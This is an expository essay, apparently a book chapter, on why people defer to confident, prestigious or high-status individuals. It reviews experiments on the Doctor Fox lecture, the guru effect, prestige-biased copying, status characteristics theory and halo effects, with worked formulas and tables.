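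*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) reports that nobody realised the lecturer was a fake. All 11 listeners said afterwards that he had stimulated their thinking. Another 44 people watched a recording and mostly liked it too, and one of them claimed to have read his publications.

The experiment had no comparison group. Nobody heard a real expert give the talk, or heard the actor read the same nonsense in a dull voice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of his charm from that of his grand introduction. Later experiments varied a lecturer's liveliness and the amount of content separately. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry (1982) reviewed them and found that liveliness had a large effect on students' ratings but a small one on what they learned, while the reverse was true of content.

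Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed the original film to new groups of students, who again rated the lecture highly. The students enjoyed it, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, they generally didn't think they had. This weakens the usual conclusion that a good performer can make people believe they have learned something from nonsense. The students may still not have recognized the lecture as nonsense, since people who learn nothing from a lecture may decide that it was too advanced for them.

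### Taking obscurity for depth

The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that readers often judge a text profound because they have failed to understand it.

His explanation starts with ordinary conversation, in which we assume that what someone tells us will be worth the effort of understanding, and look for a meaning that makes it so. If a stranger on a bus says that absence is the grammar of presence, we soon give up, but if a philosopher we admire writes the same sentence, we assume it has a worthwhile meaning and keep looking. We may think of something interesting ourselves and credit her with it. If we find nothing, we can blame ourselves and conclude that the thought is hard to grasp because it is deep. Either way, we admire her more and read her next obscure sentence with even more patience.

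A clear argument lets readers check whether its writer deserves their trust, because they can follow the steps and reject a bad one. With an obscure text, they can rely only on that trust. Sperber thinks this trust grows when admirers share their interpretations with one another, but even a solitary reader can assume that a trusted writer's obscure text is profound, and then trust the writer more because of it.

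Experiments give his account mixed support. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which had a meaningless equation added. The equation tended to raise their opinion of the research. People with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't show the effect, presumably because they were better able to see that the equation was useless.

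Difficult language on its own usually makes a worse impression. Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) replaced words in students' essays with longer synonyms, and readers thought the writers less intelligent. He also gave people one of two translations of a passage by Descartes. Readers of the more complicated translation thought the author less intelligent, even when they knew he was Descartes. This seems to count against Sperber's guru effect, since Descartes is a good candidate for a guru. But both translations made sense, and readers could tell that one was just harder to read. The guru effect should be strongest when readers can't tell whether a text is difficult because of its ideas or its prose, and Oppenheimer didn't test that.

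### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

If people use confidence only as evidence of ability, they should stop trusting a confident speaker who keeps getting things wrong. Even small children can make this kind of correction when the cue is a speaker's age. Vikram Jaswal and Leslie Neely (2006) found that three- and four-year-olds preferred to learn new words from an adult rather than a child when both had been reliable, but preferred the child when the adult had misnamed familiar objects and the child had named them correctly.

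Adults can lose trust in a confident person who turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. But an error reduced a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail than if they had expressed doubt about it, and the doubtful witness could end up more credible.

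Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore (2013) found that groups still viewed a member positively after learning that the person had been overconfident. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues, including Anderson and Moore, offered an explanation. They showed people advisers or possible colleagues who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner. After learning how well each had performed, people judged the cautious ones more favorably than those who had made overconfident claims in words, but less favorably than those who had only looked and sounded confident. A confident manner is hard to hold against someone because it doesn't commit them to a particular answer.

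Correction also depends on people checking an adviser's record. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they were. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser seemed, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record. So confidence can discourage people from checking whether it is justified, much as the students in the maths groups accepted the first answer without working it out.

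Some groups come to think less of overconfident members over time. Delroy Paulhus (1998) followed discussion groups that met weekly and found that people with inflated views of themselves made a good impression at the first meeting and a poor one by the seventh. The overconfident business students, by contrast, still had high status after a whole term. Paulhus's groups may have grown tired of boasting rather than discovered who was competent, and the business students' teammates may never have had reason to test what they claimed to know.

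The surgeon's friend can check what she tells him more easily if he asks for a figure. If she warmly tells him he'll be fine, she has said almost nothing that could turn out to be wrong, but if she says that 97 of her last 100 patients with his condition were alive a year later, he can check that against the hospital's records. Without the records, he could ask the anaesthetists who have watched her work for years which surgeon they would choose for their own operations.

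## How deference to one person spreads through a group

If the anaesthetists all name the same surgeon, a patient with a leaking heart valve has learned something about her without understanding any surgery. Their choice is a second-order cue, because it comes from how other people treat her. A long waiting list and a crowd of trainees outside her operating theatre are also second-order cues.

Second-order cues, such as other people's deference, are harder to fake than a confident manner or an expensive suit because they come from people other than the one who benefits. To fill a waiting list, a mediocre heart surgeon would need hundreds of patients and their referring doctors to choose her, and they care more about the patients' health than about her reputation.

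Deference spreads more easily online, where one person can fake the approval of many. Chellappoo cites Muchnik and colleagues (2013), who found that adding artificial upvotes to material on a website made further upvotes more likely.

Second-order cues can also mislead when everyone is honest, as with the village "wise woman" whose neighbours had only listened to one another. If one anaesthetist has watched the surgeon operate and four others are repeating her praise of him, a friend who hears from all five is still relying on one person's judgement.

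### Copying the most copied

Imagine a band of foragers with three hunters. Each newcomer picks one hunter to copy, knowing only how many times earlier learners have copied each of them. If n is that number, a newcomer picks hunter i with probability

nᵢᵏ / (n₁ᵏ + n₂ᵏ + n₃ᵏ)

where k is how strongly newcomers follow the crowd. Suppose learners have copied the first hunter six times, the second three times and the third once.

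| Value of k | Copied 6 times | Copied 3 times | Copied once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

When k is 0, newcomers ignore how popular each hunter has been. When k is 1, they copy each hunter in proportion to his past popularity, and when k is above 1, they favor the popular hunters by more than that proportion.

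Each choice adds to the count that the next newcomer sees. With k at 1, the leading hunter's expected share stays at 60%, since on average he will have 6.6 of the first 11 copies. With k at 2, he can expect 6.78, or nearly 62%. His share will probably keep growing, and in the long run almost every newcomer will copy him. With k at 0.5, his share tends to shrink, and the three hunters slowly become equally popular.

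The formula doesn't include skill. Suppose the three hunters are equally good and have each been copied once, and then a boy copies one of them because they are neighbours. The next newcomer has a 50% chance of picking the same hunter if k is 1, or 67% if k is 2. A few years later, the band may have a famous hunter who is no better than the other two.

The hunter's fame would be better evidence of his skill if the first few learners had watched all three men hunt before choosing him, but a hundred later learners who simply copied their choice would add no further evidence.

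### Titles and crowds compared

Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, compared a model of this kind with one based on first-order cues. They simulated 100 people, each with one of two equally good habits. At every step, each person chose someone to copy and adopted that person's habit, then had a small chance of switching at random.

In the first-order version, ten people had ten times as much prestige as everyone else and kept it throughout, as if they held a title. In the second-order version, everyone started equal, and each person's prestige depended on how often others had chosen them. A setting much like k controlled how strongly people favoured prestigious people.

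When random switches were rare, nearly everyone in both versions soon shared one habit, and from time to time the other replaced it. When the researchers made random switches 20 times more common, neither habit became dominant in the version with titles. In the second-order version, one habit still took over, but then the group would suddenly abandon it for the other. Under the strongest prestige bias the researchers tried, more than 80% of the group could change habits in a single step.

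Nakata and colleagues attribute this to unequal prestige. If ten people are equally prestigious, one of them changing his mind makes little difference. But when people copy whoever others copy, a few individuals end up with most of the prestige, and the whole group can follow when one of them changes his mind. The researchers think fixed titles would produce similar swings if some titles carried far more prestige than others.

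The model is closer to fashion than to medicine because neither habit helped or harmed anyone. The researchers compare its sudden turnovers to trends on social media. They also consider their second-order version unrealistic in one respect, because nearly everyone ended up copying the same person and kept doing so.

### Looking where others look

Very young children notice whom others are watching. In an experiment by Chudek and colleagues (2012), children of about four saw two women choose between objects while two bystanders watched one woman and ignored the other. Lenfesty and Morgan (2019), in *By Reverence, Not Fear*, report that the children were twice as likely to copy the woman the bystanders watched. According to Chellappoo, though, in one version the children followed her choice of artefacts but not her choice of food or drink.

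Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, ran a similar experiment with 113 students at the University of Missouri. The students designed arrowheads on a computer and took them on imaginary hunts, earning more calories the closer they came to a hidden ideal design. They could experiment and lose 167 calories out of a possible 1,000, or look at one of five other arrowheads and copy it without losing any. Before copying, they saw how many seconds each of four other people had supposedly spent examining each arrowhead.

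A computer had picked the viewing times at random, between 0 and 20 seconds, so they were unrelated to which arrowhead was best. The students still preferred arrowheads that others had apparently looked at for longer. In the last of three rounds, the researchers also showed them scores for recent hunting success, which were more useful. The students relied on the viewing times just as much as on the scores.

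If people use prestige only as a substitute for results, they should have lost interest in the viewing times at that point. But they had already played 60 hunts with only the viewing times to guide them, and may have got used to relying on them. They also had no reason to think the times were meaningless. The researchers had told them that the other players were real, and excluded the 27% who didn't believe it from the analysis. Real people who kept going back to one arrowhead might well have noticed something about it.

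### Knowing why others were copied

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, let prestige develop among real players without deceiving them. They recruited 269 people online, in groups of up to ten, for a quiz of 100 two-choice questions. On each question, players could answer themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" and copy the answer of a group member they chose. Anyone who scored over 85% won $20.

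For the first 40 questions, players in some groups could see each other's scores when deciding whom to ask, while those in other groups saw only random identity numbers. For the remaining 60, players who asked for help had to choose between two kinds of information. One was always how often others had copied each person in the first round, and the other was an identity number in some groups and a score in others.

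Players who could see scores in the first round had good reason to think that others had copied the best players. They chose to see who had been copied most, rather than an identity number, about 96% of the time, by the researchers' average estimate. When they could look at scores instead, they chose the copying record only about 3% of the time. People who defer to get information should behave this way, and the finding contradicts the arrowhead result.

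In the groups that had only ever seen identity numbers, a player's popularity carried no information about ability. The researchers predicted that these players would have no preference between the copying record and the identity numbers, and they report no strong evidence of one. But their average estimate is that players chose the copying record 83% of the time, with a plausible range from 45% to 97%. That range is consistent with indifference, but also with a strong preference for seeing who was popular. Players also lost nothing by choosing the copying record, because the identity numbers were just as useless.

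At least one player was copied more than ten times in 16 of the 20 groups that had seen scores, but in only two of the ten that hadn't. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in groups that hadn't seen scores, and their teammates copied them only two, three and five times. Even outstanding players were rarely copied when the first few people had no way to recognise their ability.

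Prestige helped players less than the researchers expected. Average scores were 69.7% where players could use a reliable copying record, 69.5% where they could see scores and 66.9% where they had neither, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. This is probably because players rarely asked for help. They did so on no more than about 15% of questions in the second round, and 68 of the 225 who finished never asked.

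### How unequal does it get?

The three hunters' prospects depended heavily on k. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) set out to measure k in people. They first simulated 400 people using almost the same formula. They added one to everyone's count, so that someone nobody had copied yet still had a chance, and made old copies gradually count for less. When k rose above about 1.25, influence went from fairly even to very unequal. At 1.5 or more, everyone ended up deferring to one person.

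The simulation's results were less extreme when the simulated people preferred to copy those near them, which limited how far any leader's influence could spread. But distance had a much smaller effect than k.

They then recruited 800 people online and put them in groups of ten. On each trial, participants saw blue and yellow dots for a second, always 42 of one colour and 38 of the other, and guessed which colour was more common. Their guesses were correct about 65% of the time. After ten trials alone, they did 40 more in which they made a guess, looked at a table of the group's members and chose someone whose guess would replace their own. The table showed how many times others had copied each person and how accurate that person's own guesses had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials. Participants earned money for correct answers.

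The researchers estimated k at 2.76. At that value, the hunter copied six times would attract 87% of newcomers, and the one copied once would attract fewer than 1%. People in the experiment could also see accuracy, so k describes only how popularity affected their choices.

Influence in the groups was very unequal. The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The average was 0.47, which would be high for a country's incomes, and inequality was probably still growing when the 40 trials ended.

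Participants relied on prestige most when they knew least about accuracy. When the table covered only the last trial, prestige had 3.35 times as much weight in their choices as accuracy. That ratio fell to 0.70 with three trials and to about 0.40 with five or ten. A single trial doesn't help much in choosing between ten people, since six or seven of them will usually have got it right.

Prestige was also least informative in these groups, because the people who created it had little information to judge by. When the table covered ten trials, someone who was one standard deviation more accurate than the rest of the group was copied about 50% more. When it covered one trial, the advantage was about 8%, and the researchers couldn't rule out that there was none. Several people with little skill became prestigious. Yet influence was as unequal in these groups as in those with ten trials, with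 a Gini coefficient of 0.51 in both. How much a group concentrates its deference on one person therefore doesn't show whether that person deserves it.

Participants in this experiment could not have been deferring to rank in the hope of a favour, because the table was anonymous, its rows changed order on every trial, and they could gain nothing from a leader except a better guess. A steep hierarchy of influence can evidently form when people defer only to get information.

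However, the researchers made everyone copy somebody on every trial, which probably gave the leaders more influence than they would otherwise have had. In the quiz, where people could decline to copy, they copied far less often, but they still copied some players more than others. Of the 225 players who finished, 91 were never asked for an answer and five were asked more than 40 times.

People who know one another can also resist this process. Morgan and colleagues mention the Aché, whose hunters play down their success by leaving their kills outside the camp for others to find. Groups may know when a member's prestige has nothing to do with the task. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, gave a quiz to 150 people in 30 established groups in Cornwall and found that members' prestige was unrelated to what they knew.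 When the groups chose someone to play a bonus round for them, they tended to pick a good scorer rather than the person they most respected.

### The laureate and the novice

A person can keep a reputation for skill after others start doing better. Miu and colleagues (2020), cited by Morgan and colleagues, found that participants in online programming competitions were more likely to copy people who had done well before, even when someone else currently had a better entry.

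In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues looked for the same kind of bias among academics. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Of the reviewers shown only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those shown neither name and 65% of those shown only Inoua's.

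The reviewers had the whole paper and knew enough to judge it, so reputation should have mattered less to them than to a newcomer in a band of hunters. Some deference to Smith was still reasonable, because checking every step of a paper takes a long time and his earlier work is evidence that he is careful.

The reviewers' treatment of Inoua is harder to justify. Few papers are by Nobel laureates, so a reviewer who sees no name should already assume that the author is probably not famous. Learning that the author is unknown shouldn't change the verdict much, but it raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points.

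A famous name doesn't always help. In an experiment that Chellappoo describes, Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) asked people to choose between quotations, attributing some to famous people and others to unknown authors. They found no significant preference for the famous names. Perhaps people feel able to decide for themselves whether they like a sentence, whereas a reviewer who is unsure about a proof has more reason to rely on someone else's reputation.

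### Is "prestige bias" one thing?

Chellappoo doubts that all of this belongs under one heading. In fieldwork and ordinary speech, prestigious people are those whom others admire and treat with respect, but in laboratory experiments they are often just those whom others look at or copy. One can easily occur without the other. Many people revered the physicist Stephen Hawking, but hardly any of them tried to do what he did.

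She thinks experimenters have taken their definition of prestige from the theory they are supposed to be testing. It is as if someone testing whether depression involves low serotonin had defined depression as low serotonin. She is particularly critical of the arrowhead experiment, in which the students never saw a person, let alone anyone deferring to one. They had to read numbers and work out what these implied, which looks more like ordinary reasoning than an evolved instinct. They may also have assumed that most people were choosing the arrowheads they looked at longest, and gone along with the majority.

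"Bias" is also ambiguous. It could mean an automatic tendency to attend to certain people, or a rule that people apply deliberately when they think it will help. Only an automatic bias would lead us to expect anything distinctive, such as that people will copy the prestigious even when prestige is no guide to skill, and won't realise they are doing it. If people copy the prestigious only when it makes sense to, their goals are enough to explain the copying without an evolved bias.

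Chellappoo compares women in Fiji, who learn from respected older women which fish to avoid in pregnancy, with a pregnant woman in Cambridge who asks her mother and her doctor about soft cheese. Nobody would use an evolved bias to explain the Cambridge woman's behaviour, and Chellappoo sees no need to explain the Fijian women's behaviour that way either.

The quiz and the dot experiment both support her. Quiz players used prestige when it was informative and stopped using it when they could see scores. In the dot experiment, people relied on prestige less as they learned more about accuracy.

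Defenders of an evolved bias can answer with another simulation by Morgan and colleagues, in which natural selection acted for 5,000 generations on people who did better the more skilled the person they copied. The simulated people evolved a k of around 3, close to the 2.76 that the researchers had measured. The simulation also unexpectedly predicted that k should rise slightly as information about accuracy improves, and the researchers found this pattern when they went back to their data.

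This is good evidence that people's sensitivity to prestige is useful, but a person reasoning sensibly about whom to copy might settle on a similar value without having inherited it. The simulation also wrongly predicted that people would always give prestige more weight than accuracy. When the table covered three or more trials, they gave accuracy more weight. The researchers suggest that this is because irrelevant things distort prestige in real life but not in the simulation. If so, people were allowing for the unreliability of prestige, as Chellappoo would expect.

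She names two kinds of evidence that would favour an automatic bias: children copying a prestigious adult's useless actions, and people following prestige without knowing it. On the first, the experiments with the head teacher and the watched stranger gave conflicting results. On the second, Priestley and Mesoudi (2015) found that Reddit users ranked social influence low among their reasons for voting on what others had posted, although the experiment with artificial upvotes suggests that it affects such votes. The two studies covered different questions and different people, so a better test would be to add false votes and then ask the same people why they voted as they did.

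Deference can spread through a group whichever side of this debate is right. Chellappoo accepts that people can end up thinking alike without an automatic bias. If everyone in a town trusts their doctor for good reasons, and the doctors all advise against soft cheese in pregnancy, pregnant women across the town will avoid it. The same will happen if the doctors agree because they all copied one colleague.

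## How a reputation for ability carries over to unrelated questions

If dinner guests keep asking a heart surgeon about pensions after learning that another guest is a pensions adviser, they are probably deferring to the surgeon's rank.

*The evolution of prestige* is inconsistent about whether prestige carries over to unrelated fields. In one passage, Henrich and Gil-White imagine someone who gives an excellent grass hockey player no special deference because he doesn't care about hockey. In another, they write that prestigious people are "influential even beyond their domain of expertise". Jiménez and Mesoudi point out this contradiction. They expect people to rely on a reputation from another field more often when it is hard to tell who is good at the task at hand.

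Sociologists call it status generalisation when an attribute from outside a group affects who has influence inside it. Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins (1957) saw it in mock juries drawn from the jury pools of Chicago and St Louis. Business owners talked more than labourers and the other jurors thought them more helpful, though owning a business does not obviously prepare someone to weigh evidence.

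### From an attribute to influence

Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed status characteristics theory from the 1960s onwards to explain results like this. The theory covers groups, such as juries, whose members want to get something right and think they should take account of one another's opinions. It mostly doesn't cover guests at a party.

Berger's group used the term "specific status characteristics" for attributes, such as skill at arithmetic, that lead people to expect a good performance on one sort of task. People link diffuse status characteristics, such as occupation, education and gender, to ability in general.

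If a jury includes a surgeon and a cleaner, the jurors notice the two occupations because they differ. On a jury of twelve surgeons, occupation would give nobody an advantage.

The jurors then treat occupation as relevant to the verdict unless something shows that it isn't, which Berger's group called the burden of proof assumption. Anyone who doubts that surgeons are good judges of witnesses has to make the case. Since people mostly form these expectations without noticing, the subject may never come up.

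Each juror combines everything that stands out about a person into one expectation of how well that person will do. If the surgeon is also the youngest person in the room, her age counts too. When a new member joins, the others take that person's attributes into account, and they still use what they learned by comparing themselves with someone who has since left.

These expectations affect how the jurors behave. The others ask the surgeon for her opinion more often, so she says more, and they judge her suggestions more kindly. When she and the cleaner disagree, he is more likely to give way. By the end of the afternoon she has contributed more than he has, which seems to confirm the jurors' expectations.

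In this account, people defer because they want the right answer, but they have poor evidence that the person they defer to knows it. The jurors give way to the surgeon because they expect her to be right, having overestimated how much a surgeon's skill helps in judging witnesses. An observer might wrongly conclude that they were deferring to her rank.

*Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that the burden of proof assumption is inconsistent with the theory's own idea of a general expectation about ability. The surgeon's case suggests why the two might not fit together well. If the jurors already believe that surgeons are better than cleaners at most things, they have a reason to think her occupation is relevant and don't need a rule that presumes it. Their belief can also be more or less accurate. A rule that treats any attribute as relevant until somebody objects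 would give a juror some extra influence for singing well.

### The arithmetic of expectations

In *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1977), Berger and his colleagues turned these steps into formulas. They count the links between a person and success at the task. The surgeon's chain has four links: she has a certain occupation, people associate that occupation with general ability, they associate general ability with good judgement about the evidence, and they expect good judgement to produce the right verdict. A second chain, of five links, also counts in her favour. It runs through the contrast between her occupation and the cleaner's, which the jurors associate with getting the verdict wrong.

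A chain of n links has a strength f(n), and shorter chains are stronger. Researchers commonly use f(4) = 0.1358 and f(5) = 0.0542. The surgeon's expectation value, e, is then

e = 1 − (1 − 0.1358)(1 − 0.0542) = 0.183

The cleaner's value is −0.183, so she has an advantage over him of 0.365.

If the surgeon had a second advantage of the same kind, such as a better education, the multiplication would include two more chains and her value would rise to 0.332. This is slightly less than double, because each further attribute in the same direction adds less. Unfavourable attributes are combined separately in the same way, but their result is negative. The final value is the sum of the two results, so one favourable and one unfavourable attribute of equal strength would cancel out.

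Known skill at the task itself has chains of only two and three links, whose strengths of 0.6321 and 0.3175 combine to give 0.749. Suppose the dinner guests had to choose a pension together and knew that the adviser was better at pensions but had the less prestigious occupation. The surgeon would get 0.183 for her occupation and −0.749 for pensions, a total of −0.566, and the adviser would get 0.566. The guests should therefore listen mostly to him, but her occupation would still narrow the gap between them by about a quarter.

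A second formula predicts what happens when two people disagree:

P(S) = m + q(eₚ − eₒ)

P(S) is the probability that a person, p, stays with their first answer after learning that a partner, o, has chosen differently. The term in brackets is p's advantage over o. The constant m is how often people stay when neither has an advantage, and q is how strongly expectations affect whether they stay. Researchers estimate both constants separately for each experiment.

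James Moore (1968) told women at a junior college that their partner was either a Stanford student or still at high school. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, give an m of 0.6547 and a q of 0.0557 for his experiment. For a woman with an advantage of 0.365, the probability of staying is

0.6547 + 0.0557 × 0.365 = 0.675

A woman with a disadvantage of the same size has a 0.634 probability of keeping her answer. Over 44 disagreements, she would keep it about 30 times against the high-school pupil and about 28 times against the Stanford student.

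### Two strangers and some rectangles

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from one experimental set-up. Each participant learns that they differ in some respect from a partner, who is either imaginary or another participant they can't see. Participants then look at pairs of black-and-white patterns and decide which pattern in each pair contains more white. The amounts are almost equal, so the choice is very hard, but the researchers tell participants that every pair has a correct answer and that some people are good at finding it. Each participant makes a first choice, sees the partner's choice and then makes a final one. The researchers invent most of the disagreements and count how often participants keep their first choice when the partner disagrees.

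This removes many other reasons for deferring, because the partner can't frown, interrupt or return a favour, and has given no argument. Participants may still want to seem cooperative, since the researchers encourage them to consider the partner's opinion.

Thye and Kalkhoff collected 28 experiments of this type, published between 1968 and 2002. The value of q was positive in all of them, meaning that people with the higher-status attribute kept their own answers more often. It ranged from 0.005, in an experiment on gender with 43 participants by Martha Foschi and Vanessa Lapointe (2002), to 0.22, in an experiment by Barry Markovsky, Le Roy Smith and Joseph Berger (1984). The next table shows what the published constants imply for someone with an advantage or disadvantage of 0.365. It also includes an experiment by Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*.

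| Experiment | m | q | Stays with higher status | Stays with lower status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foschi and Lapointe | 0.54 | 0.005 | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Moore | 0.65 | 0.056 | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| Markovsky and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.220 | 65.6% | 49.5% |
| Bianchi and Walker | 0.64 | 0.40 | 78.6% | 49.4% |

Some of the variation comes from the equipment. When participants met their partner over closed-circuit television, q was about 0.04 higher than in the original set-up, and in one computerised version it was about 0.05 lower. Those are large shifts, given that half the experiments had a q below 0.1. Thye and Kalkhoff controlled for the equipment, the number of trials and the sample size, and still found substantial differences that they couldn't explain.

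Researchers also exclude participants who were suspicious, didn't care about the answer or ignored their partner on principle, and the proportion excluded ranged from none to half. Experiments that excluded more people had a lower m, but q was no different, so selective exclusion probably didn't create the effect of status. The results still describe only people who were willing to listen to their partner.

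### Giving status to a made-up label

Stanford students probably do better than high-school pupils on many tests, so Moore's participants had some reason to expect more of them. Bianchi and Walker used invented labels that nobody could have had an opinion about. They asked women at a Midwestern university to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and told each woman that her choices revealed a "response style", either S2 or Q2. Her partner, whom she saw in a recorded video that she believed was live, always had the other style.

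The researchers then showed participants how eight earlier students had supposedly done at ranking items for survival on the moon. In these results, every S2 had done very well and every Q2 had done badly. Next, participants judged the rectangles with one partner and matched words in an invented "primitive" language with a new partner. Half did these tasks in the opposite order.

On both tasks, women labelled S2 rejected their partner's answers more often than women labelled Q2 did. They also thought themselves more able than their partner, and described S2s in general as more competent and more likely to lead. Within about an hour, the labels had become something like a mark of status.

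The effect of the label weakened somewhat over time, and its size depended on the order of the tasks. Five participants who did the rectangles first said they felt much better at language than at spatial problems, so they may have been relying on beliefs about their own abilities instead of the label. The final sample was also small and uniform, with 100 white women, after the researchers excluded 34 others.

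Eight results from a survival puzzle are weak evidence about who can compare patches of white, but participants had almost nothing else to go on, so it made sense to use the label. The experiment shows that weak evidence can be enough to make people defer in these conditions. It doesn't show whether they would have ignored a partner known to be good with rectangles in favour of one with the right label.

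### When people can choose their expert

In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) gave people this kind of choice. They reused the quiz from the team's earlier work on copying, with questions about geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. The experiment began with 397 people in groups of up to ten, and players could again answer for themselves or copy someone else.

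For the first 60 questions, players who asked for help saw how well each of the others was doing on the question's topic. They picked the highest scorer available about 96% of the time, so being copied was a good sign of ability. For the last 40 questions, they no longer saw scores and had to choose between two other pieces of information, such as how often others had copied each person on this topic and how often on a different one. In one set of groups, players chose between seeing how often others had copied each person on a different topic and seeing a random identity number for each person.

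| Choice of information | Chose the first | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on another topic | 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on another topic | 92% | 14% |
| Times copied on another topic, or a random number | 89% | 7% |

The figures in the middle column are the researchers' average estimates. Players strongly preferred to rely on a reputation in the relevant field, and used one from another field mainly when the alternative was useless. When they had only a reputation from another field to go by, they seldom copied anybody. They asked for help on 7% of questions and answered the rest themselves.

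People who cared only about being right would behave much like this. If the players made a mistake, it was to let reputations for general ability carry over too little, because they almost always chose the topic score over the overall score. They couldn't have known it, but for geography and languages, a player's overall score in the first round predicted later performance on the topic slightly better than the topic score did, because it was based on 60 questions instead of 15.

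The quiz made it easy to keep fields apart because every question had a topic label and players had already tried all four topics. Brand and colleagues suspect that people who know less about the fields misjudge where one ends and another begins. Someone unfamiliar with science may see a physicist and a biologist as two scientists and ask either about physics, while another scientist would ask the physicist. The players were also choosing between columns of numbers, rather than deciding whether to keep listening to a famous surgeon.

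Very young children can also distinguish between fields when deciding whom to copy. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012), young children tended to copy the woman that bystanders had watched, and the study also varied what she was doing at the time. Brand and colleagues report that the children copied her choice of objects if the bystanders had watched her using objects, but her choice of food if they had watched her choosing food. The children evidently hadn't concluded that she was an important person to copy in everything. They may not have thought she was skilled either, since choosing a snack takes little skill.

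In the three Fijian villages, reputations seemed to carry over from one field to another. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that this happened much more with a reputation for fishing or growing yams than with one for knowing medicinal plants. Perhaps villagers rely more on successes they can see, or perhaps the best fishermen really were good at growing yams.

### How much does one ability reveal about another?

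In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability, which he called g, explained this. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests, though they still disagree about its cause. If people who are good at one thing are usually better than average at another, then a reputation for the first gives someone deciding whom to ask some evidence about the second, whether the link comes from intelligence, schooling or money.

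In the quiz, people's scores on one topic in the first round were evidence of how they would score on a different topic in the second, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.55. If abilities follow a bell curve, the better of two people on one topic will also be better on the other between 59% and 69% of the time. Some of the correlation may reflect effort, because a player who clicks through without reading will do badly on every topic.

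Suppose surgical skill and knowledge of pensions correlate at 0.3, towards the bottom of that range. Suppose also that the surgeon is three standard deviations above average at surgery, which makes her better than about 99.9% of people. Her expected knowledge of pensions is then 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 82% of people. She would know more about pensions than a randomly chosen guest about 74% of the time, but more than an adviser who is two standard deviations above average on the subject only about 12% of the time.

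The guests therefore had a decent reason to ask the surgeon while they thought the others at the table were ordinary guests, but almost none once they knew about the adviser. They should also have expected much less of her on pensions than on heart valves. People who assume she is also better than 99.9% of people at pensions are making a large mistake, even though the correlation is real.

Her fame probably deserves less weight than it gets in this calculation. Medical training selects for people who do well in examinations, so the guests can infer most of what her career shows about her general ability just from knowing that she is a surgeon. Her being the most renowned surgeon in the country may have more to do with steady hands, long practice and a good research team, none of which helps her answer questions about pensions.

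General ability also helps people learn quickly, but they still have to do the learning. The surgeon could probably master pension rules faster than most people, but she hasn't had any reason to. Her intelligence should count for more when everyone is reasoning from the same facts, as in a logic puzzle, than when the answer depends on knowing this year's tax rules.

Brand and colleagues think generalists have an advantage on some public questions. Good decisions about climate policy require understanding evidence, politics and administration as well as the climate, so a widely respected thinker might be as useful as a climate scientist who knows the data extremely well but has never dealt with a government. This is plausible where the same abilities help with every part of the problem, though a group with one specialist of each kind would be even better.

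### Halo effects and experts outside their field

A good impression of someone can spread to qualities that have little to do with it. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying army officers' ratings of their men. For three of the officers, ratings of physique correlated on average at 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these figures were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. The officers seemed to have formed an overall opinion of each man and let it influence how they rated each quality.

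Ratings like these can't prove a halo effect on their own, because good qualities may in fact occur together. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) avoided this problem by showing 118 students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating.

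The students denied that liking him had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold version believed that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of his accent and mannerisms. If admiration for a surgeon's skill works in the same way, her friends may think they have judged her remarks about pensions on their merits even when her reputation has swayed them. However, Nisbett and Wilson studied how warmth affects ratings of traits such as accent, so a separate study would need to test whether admiration for someone's skill affects how people judge their opinions on unrelated facts.

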